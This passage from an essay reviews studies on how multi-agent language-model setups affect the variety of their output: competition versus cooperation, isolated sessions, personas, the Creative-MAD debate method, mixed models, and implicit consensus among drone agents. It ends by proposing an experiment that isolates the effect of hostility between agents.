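| Condition | CORE | Different words | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.163 | 1,059 | 2.03 | 0.604 |
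| Competitive | 0.155 | 1,163 | 1.97 | 0.600 |
| Neutral | 0.247 | 1,699 | 1.90 | 0.637 |

Competitive agents used about a third fewer different words than agents in casual conversation, but 10% more than cooperative agents. Pandey and colleagues nevertheless associate competition with "more constrained vocabularies" than cooperation in their abstract. They base that claim on β, which did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.84). The difference in α is significant (p = 0.037) and shows that competitive agents relied slightly less on a few common words than cooperative agents did. But Pandey and colleagues also report more repetition in competitive dialogues on a separate measure of repeated words, so the evidence on repetition is mixed.

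Because the agents take turns, the similarity term s compares one agent's words with the other's, so it could have shown whether competing agents write less alike. But Pandey and colleagues report s only as part of the combined score, so readers can't tell whether it rose or fell.

Competition narrowed the language compared with small talk, but not clearly compared with cooperation. Even the difference from small talk may have little to do with competition, because each condition had its own subject. People negotiating a price keep using words such as *offer* and *price*, however friendly they are, while a casual conversation can cover any subject.

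The models' limited abilities matter too. In one competitive dialogue, a small Mistral model and a small Llama model kept repeating "I have a great deal for you", each time after almost the same sentence. This dialogue scored 0.004, but some casual conversations were also repetitive. The highest-scoring conversation, at 0.866, began with thriller recommendations and turned into a story about a time traveller. Ma and colleagues might have counted that change as topic shift.

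## Can agents stay different without opposing each other?

Hostility is only one possible source of the variety in the earlier experiments. The GPT-2 poets drifted apart somewhat even without opposition, and mixing models widened the prompted poets' vocabulary. An agent that has read something the others haven't also has different material to work with, whether or not it opposes them. If independence, different models or different information account for most of the variety, hostility may add little.

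### Agents that never meet

Copies of one model can converge more when they are kept from reading each other, although separating agents is the simplest way to try to prevent convergence. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked language models for new products that college students could buy for under $50, and compared the answers with 200 ideas that business students produced in 2021. They measured set diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.773. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote ideas in lists of 100, but only 0.452 when it wrote each idea in a separate session.

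This is probably because every new session starts with the ideas the model is most likely to produce. When the model writes a long list, it soon uses those up, and its earlier items remain in its context. Copies that work alone make the same first choice even though they don't influence each other.

Different starting points helped much more than isolation. Diversity rose to 0.757 when the prompt included random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, and to 0.735 with random design constraints, such as a product that must fold flat to fit in an envelope. Diversity reached 0.739 when GPT-4o had to find a new solution to a problem a student had identified. A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt raised it only to 0.686. The successful additions all gave the model something new to work with in the task itself, which fits Qian's suggestion to give agents different information.

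A persona alone doesn't guarantee variety. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which GPT-4 helped produce business ideas for reusing and recycling materials. In that study, random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons.

One of their methods resembles opposition because it had the model move away from each idea without specifying a direction. The model made each of 100 ideas bolder, then did so again. Diversity was 0.575, well below the 0.679 for ordinary GPT-4o ideas. Many of the bolder products were now scented. Each idea differed from its original, but many had changed in the same way, much as the hostile GPT-4 poets all ended up writing about moonlight. Stranger personas, including Martians, produced ideas further from the students', but these still formed clusters.

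These comparisons measure diversity, not quality. In a separate test, potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's products than the students' (46.4% against 40.4% on average), and the student ideas least like anything GPT-4 had proposed tended to be the least appealing. Some of the ideas that make a collection more varied may therefore be weak.

### Debate with dissimilar peers

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to keep agents different while they still read and used each other's work. Their method, Creative-MAD, starts from an ordinary debate. Five copies of a model answer a prompt and revise their answers over two rounds, then another copy picks the best answer.

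Creative-MAD gives each agent a fixed thinking style throughout: analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical. Before each revision, the program compares the embeddings of all the answers and shows each agent only the two least like its own. The instructions stay cooperative, as each agent has to filter out clichés and combine the best elements of what it reads into a stronger answer.

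Nguyen and colleagues ran every method 15 times on each prompt, divided the 15 final answers into three groups of five, and averaged the groups' Vendi scores, which can be at most 5. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 300 prompts that each asked for a scientific idea related to a keyword, with quality scored by a larger Qwen model:

| Method | Vendi score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 2.54 | 66.5 |
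| One model revising its own answer | 2.59 | 69.7 |
| Five answers and a judge, no debate | 2.58 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary debate | 2.47 | 74.0 |
| Debate between agents with different professions | 2.58 | 72.2 |
| Creative-MAD | 3.04 | 71.5 |

Debate lowered the Vendi score here by only 0.07, or less than 3%, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it "actively suppresses" diversity. Five separate runs of the model already amounted to only about two and a half different answers, so most of the sameness was there before any agent had read another's work. Still, ordinary debate scored below a single model in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, and the drop was larger for some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B (from 3.19 to 2.72 on scientific ideas). Longer debates reduced variety further. With five rounds instead of two, Qwen's score fell to 2.38, while quality rose to 78.0.

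Creative-MAD scored 23% higher than ordinary debate but 2.5 points lower on quality. On the other three tasks (persuasive essays, household problems with a limited set of objects, and general creative writing), Qwen's quality with Creative-MAD was at least as high as with ordinary debate. In a small test, one person compared the two methods on 40 prompts and found Creative-MAD's set of answers more varied on 35. On quality, Creative-MAD won 9 comparisons, ordinary debate won 10, and 21 were ties.

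Choosing dissimilar peers instead of random ones accounts for only 0.16 of the total 0.57 gain in Vendi score. When agents kept their thinking styles, the score was 2.75 if they read the two answers most like their own, 2.88 if they read two random answers, and 3.04 if they read the two least similar.

It is surprising that this choice helped, because in averaging models of opinion, agents that move towards their most distant peers quickly close the gaps between them. With text, though, an agent that combines its own idea with a very different one may produce a third idea that resembles neither.

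Creative-MAD also contains a little opposition. One agent has a critical style, which its prompt describes as "critical and adversarial", and is instructed to look for what a contrarian would notice. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a version without that agent, so its contribution is unknown.

Some of the extra variety comes from agents that ignore the task. One agent was asked how to carry an antique lamp that was too big for a backpack, using the backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. It reflected on the lamp's value but never explained how to carry it. In another case, the user asked for a haiku and got a long discussion of the nature of haiku.

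### Does each session need internal variety?

Nguyen and colleagues also claim to prove that variety across sessions requires variety among the agents within a session. But suppose the agents in one session all settle on a poem about gulls, those in a second on ice, and those in a third on a ship-owner's debts. The three final poems are completely different, even though no variety is left within any session. Variety within sessions also doesn't guarantee variety across them. Every session could keep one poem on each subject, and the judge could choose the one about gulls every time.

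The proof assumes that the sessions are independent, that the prompt never changes, and that random word choice is the only source of variation. These assumptions allow the first case, since random word choice could lead each session to a different answer. The proof rules that case out with an underived claim that when agents within each session grow more alike, the final answers also grow more alike across sessions. That follows only if the sessions all converge towards the same answer.

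A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose each answer is a number, and the judge picks one at random from each session. Then

variance of final answers = average variance within sessions + variance of the session averages.

Suppose five agents start each session from independent numbers with a variance of 1. If they all settle on their average, the variance within each session falls to zero, and the variance of the final answers across sessions falls to 1/5. If they instead all adopt the starting answer of one agent chosen at random, the variance within each session still falls to zero, but the variance across sessions stays at 1. Debate reduces variety across sessions when it blends answers or draws them towards a shared favourite, but not necessarily when the group follows one of its members.

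In practice, copies of one model do seem to tend towards the same answers. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the answers from five ordinary debates and found that they overlapped in a single region, which fits the diversity collapse that Chen and colleagues found in research proposals. Internal variety may well help avoid this, but a designer can also change the prompt from one session to the next, as Terwiesch and colleagues did with their personas. The proof excludes that option because it assumes a fixed prompt.

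### Different models

Mixing models can produce more variety than a carefully designed debate. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the five agents a different small model. These are the Vendi scores:

| Method | Scientific ideas | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B only, no debate | 2.58 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B only, Creative-MAD | 3.04 | 1.67 |
| Five models, no debate | 3.41 | 2.89 |
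| Five models, ordinary debate | 3.29 | 2.63 |
| Five models, Creative-MAD | 3.91 | 3.08 |

Five different models that never read each other's answers gave more varied answers than five Qwen agents using Creative-MAD. On scientific ideas, some of that advantage may come from the particular models, since Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.19 on its own. The choice of models can hardly explain the advantage on household problems, where none of the four models tested separately scored above 1.8 without debate.

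Terwiesch and colleagues found a smaller benefit from mixing models. A pool of product ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.773. However, three of the four models scored at least 0.752 alone, so the pool was barely better than its best members. Mixing probably helps most when each model's range is narrow.

### Discussing together, deciding separately

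Agents can also share everything they know and still act differently, provided that nothing forces them into a joint decision. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, compared two arrangements. Under explicit consensus, agents discuss a problem, vote, and all carry out the winning action. Under implicit consensus, they read the same discussion but each chooses its own action. The average deviation in round t is

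d(t) = (1/N) Σ distance(a_i(t), μ(t)),

where N is the number of agents, a_i(t) is agent i's action, and μ(t) is the group's most common action, or the mean if the actions are amounts. Wu and Ito expected performance to peak at a moderate deviation. With too little, the group would overlook alternatives, and with too much, it would lose coordination.

In the main task, agents flew drones over a ten-by-ten grid with up to three disasters at a time. The disasters could move or change in severity, and new ones could appear. The drones covered 95.2% of the disasters under implicit consensus, 67.9% under explicit consensus, and 75.4% when they chose at random. The task heavily favours implicit consensus, because explicit consensus sends every drone to the same square.

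A fairer comparison is with drones that acted separately and never communicated, which covered 84.3%. Discussion thus added about 11 percentage points by helping the drones spread out. In one exchange, a logistics drone explained that it had picked its position to avoid overlapping with the others. A hostile agent might also use the others' positions to choose a different one, but this drone did so for a goal they all shared.

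Coverage was highest when the average deviation was about 2 to 3.5 squares. That range partly reflects the layout of the map. Suppose two fires are five squares apart and five drones sensibly split up, with three going to one fire and two to the other. Three drones have a deviation of 0 and two have a deviation of 5, so the average is 2. The drones could agree completely about this plan and still count as moderately divergent.

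Separate decisions helped more when conditions were less stable. Their lead over explicit consensus was 16 percentage points when the disasters rarely changed, 34 points when they changed about every two rounds, and 32 points when they changed every round. Giving the drones different roles, such as protecting casualties or power lines, also raised coverage overall. In the most stable conditions, however, drones with identical roles did slightly better (94.2% versus 92.8%).

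Implicit consensus also outperformed explicit consensus in two other tasks. One was limiting false rumours in a network, which again rewards agents for covering different places. In the other, agents paid into a fund that produced a benefit only if the total reached a changing threshold. They reached it 89.4% of the time under implicit consensus and 76.5% under explicit consensus. The fund result is more informative than the rumour result because only the total mattered, so agents gained nothing just by being in different places. Wu and Ito suggest that when a misleading rumour about the threshold circulates, an agent that doubts it can make up the shortfall.

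To see whether any kind of deviation would do, they also built a mathematical model:

x_i(t + 1) = (1 − α)x_i(t) + αμ(t) + γ(a*(t) − x_i(t)) + βε_i(t).

In the model, an agent's position x_i moves towards the group's mean μ with strength α and towards the best current action a* with strength γ, with added random noise ε_i of strength β. Performance usually fell as the noise increased, although a little noise could help when the pull towards the best action was strong enough. The model therefore mostly fails to reproduce the expected peak at moderate disagreement, which appeared in experiments. Disagreement seems to help much more when it reflects different information or priorities than when it is random.

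### Critics and teams

One agent's criticism can change another's idea without making the two agents opponents. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose research ideas, criticise them and revise them. They tested ten arrangements on seven topics and collected 7,000 ideas. They measured variety as the share of ideas left after a program removed near-duplicates.

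Without criticism, 69% of the ideas survived. One round of criticism and revision raised the share to 77%. Using more critics at the same time raised it to 80% with three critics and 79% with four. Repeating the cycle raised it more, to 85% after three rounds and 86% after four.

More rounds therefore increased variety here, although they reduced it in Nguyen and colleagues' ordinary debates. The likely reason is that agents read different things in the two setups. Ueda and colleagues had each idea revised in response to criticism of that idea, whereas debating agents combine several competing answers. The Qwen results fit this explanation, since answers became slightly more varied (2.59, up from 2.54) when a model revised its own. It is also possible that revision merely adds detail, and a program that compares embeddings can then rate two versions of the same idea as different.

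The effect of a specialist role depended on which agent held it. When the critic was a specialist, such as a physicist, variety stayed about the same (76%), but the ideas took 55% of the top ten places in a contest against ideas from one round of ordinary self-criticism. When the proposer was a specialist, variety rose to 81%, but the ideas took 45% of the top places. These differences are small, and GPT-4 was the only judge. Ueda and colleagues recommend combining three critics with two or three rounds, although none of their ten arrangements did so.

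A group can also produce better ideas without producing more varied ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, compared 4,541 ideas from teams of agents with 341 from human teams. The problems included plastic waste and an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source. The researchers measured creativity by multiplying the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, with nearly all of the difference coming from novelty.

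Giving the agents different personas did not improve the score of GPT-4.1 teams, which was 0.267 with personas and 0.269 without. The personas made ideas more useful but less novel. Teams of six did no better than teams of three. The form of discussion mattered more for GPT-4.1, whose score rose from 0.212 without discussion to 0.308 when agents repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with earlier ones. The reasoning model o3, at high reasoning effort, scored between 0.322 and 0.345 with or without discussion.

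These scores rate individual ideas, so a hundred teams could propose much the same scheme and all score well. But in some of Hu and colleagues' runs without discussion, agents generated ideas independently, and in others they saw earlier ideas and had to produce different ones. Comparing the Vendi scores of the resulting collections would show whether asking agents to differ produces more variety than isolating them.

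### How these methods compare with opposition

The table below lists some of these methods alongside negative decoding, the adjustment of word scores that made the GPT-2 poets diverge. The rows use different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the gains can't be ranked.

| Method and comparison | Variety | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative decoding, compared with no opposition (Zhang and Eger) | Distinct-1: 0.120 to 0.167 | Fluency: 3.9 to 3.5 out of 5 | A second model scores every word |
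| Creative-MAD, compared with ordinary debate (Nguyen and colleagues) | Vendi: 2.47 to 3.04 | 74.0 to 71.5 | About 30% less text to read |
| Five models, compared with Qwen only, no debate (Nguyen and colleagues) | Vendi: 2.58 to 3.41 | 67.2 to 79.2 | Access to five models |
| Random personas, compared with a plain prompt (Terwiesch and colleagues) | Diversity: 0.679 to 0.757 | No comparison | A short addition to the prompt |
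| Three rounds of criticism, compared with one (Ueda and colleagues) | Ideas kept: 77% to 85% | About equal | Two more rounds |

The five-model group's higher quality may be partly due to stronger models in the mixture. Even so, none of the alternatives requires hostility between agents, and only negative decoding requires access to a model's word scores, which many commercial services restrict.

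Creative-MAD takes little compute for a debate method, but each final answer still requires 16 model calls: five first answers, ten revisions and one verdict. Someone who wants a wide range of rough ideas might do better to use those calls for 16 answers from varied prompts. Terwiesch and colleagues found that generating more ideas also helps. As GPT-4o's pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478.

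### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives the same agents the same budget and changes only how they relate to each other. A direct test could use six copies of one model in two groups of three. All six would start from the same set of first drafts in every condition, rewrite their drafts three times, and read two texts of similar length before each rewrite:

| Condition | Texts the agent reads | Instruction |
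|---|---|---|
| Independent | Two unrelated texts | Improve your draft |
| Friendly | Two random drafts from the other group | Use them to improve your draft |
| Dissimilar peers | The two least similar drafts from the other group | Use them to improve your draft |
| Polite difference | Two random drafts from the other group | Write something they don't cover |
| Hostile | Two random drafts from the other group | You dislike these writers, so write something they don't cover |

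The last two conditions differ only in the dislike. Without the polite version, researchers can't separate the effect of hostility from that of a plain request for something different. The poetry experiment lacked this control.

Researchers would need to measure the distance between the groups from the first draft onwards, and the Vendi score within each session and across repeated sessions. People who don't know the conditions should rate the quality of the drafts and check that each one still does the task, which would catch answers like the meditation on the lamp. After the third rewrite, every agent could revise once more under the same neutral instruction, to show whether any difference lasts without the original instruction. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a different model for each agent, and again with different background information in each prompt.

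Dislike would have added to the divergence only if the hostile groups moved further apart than the politely different ones. In that case, comparing the groups' ratings would show how much the extra distance had lowered them.
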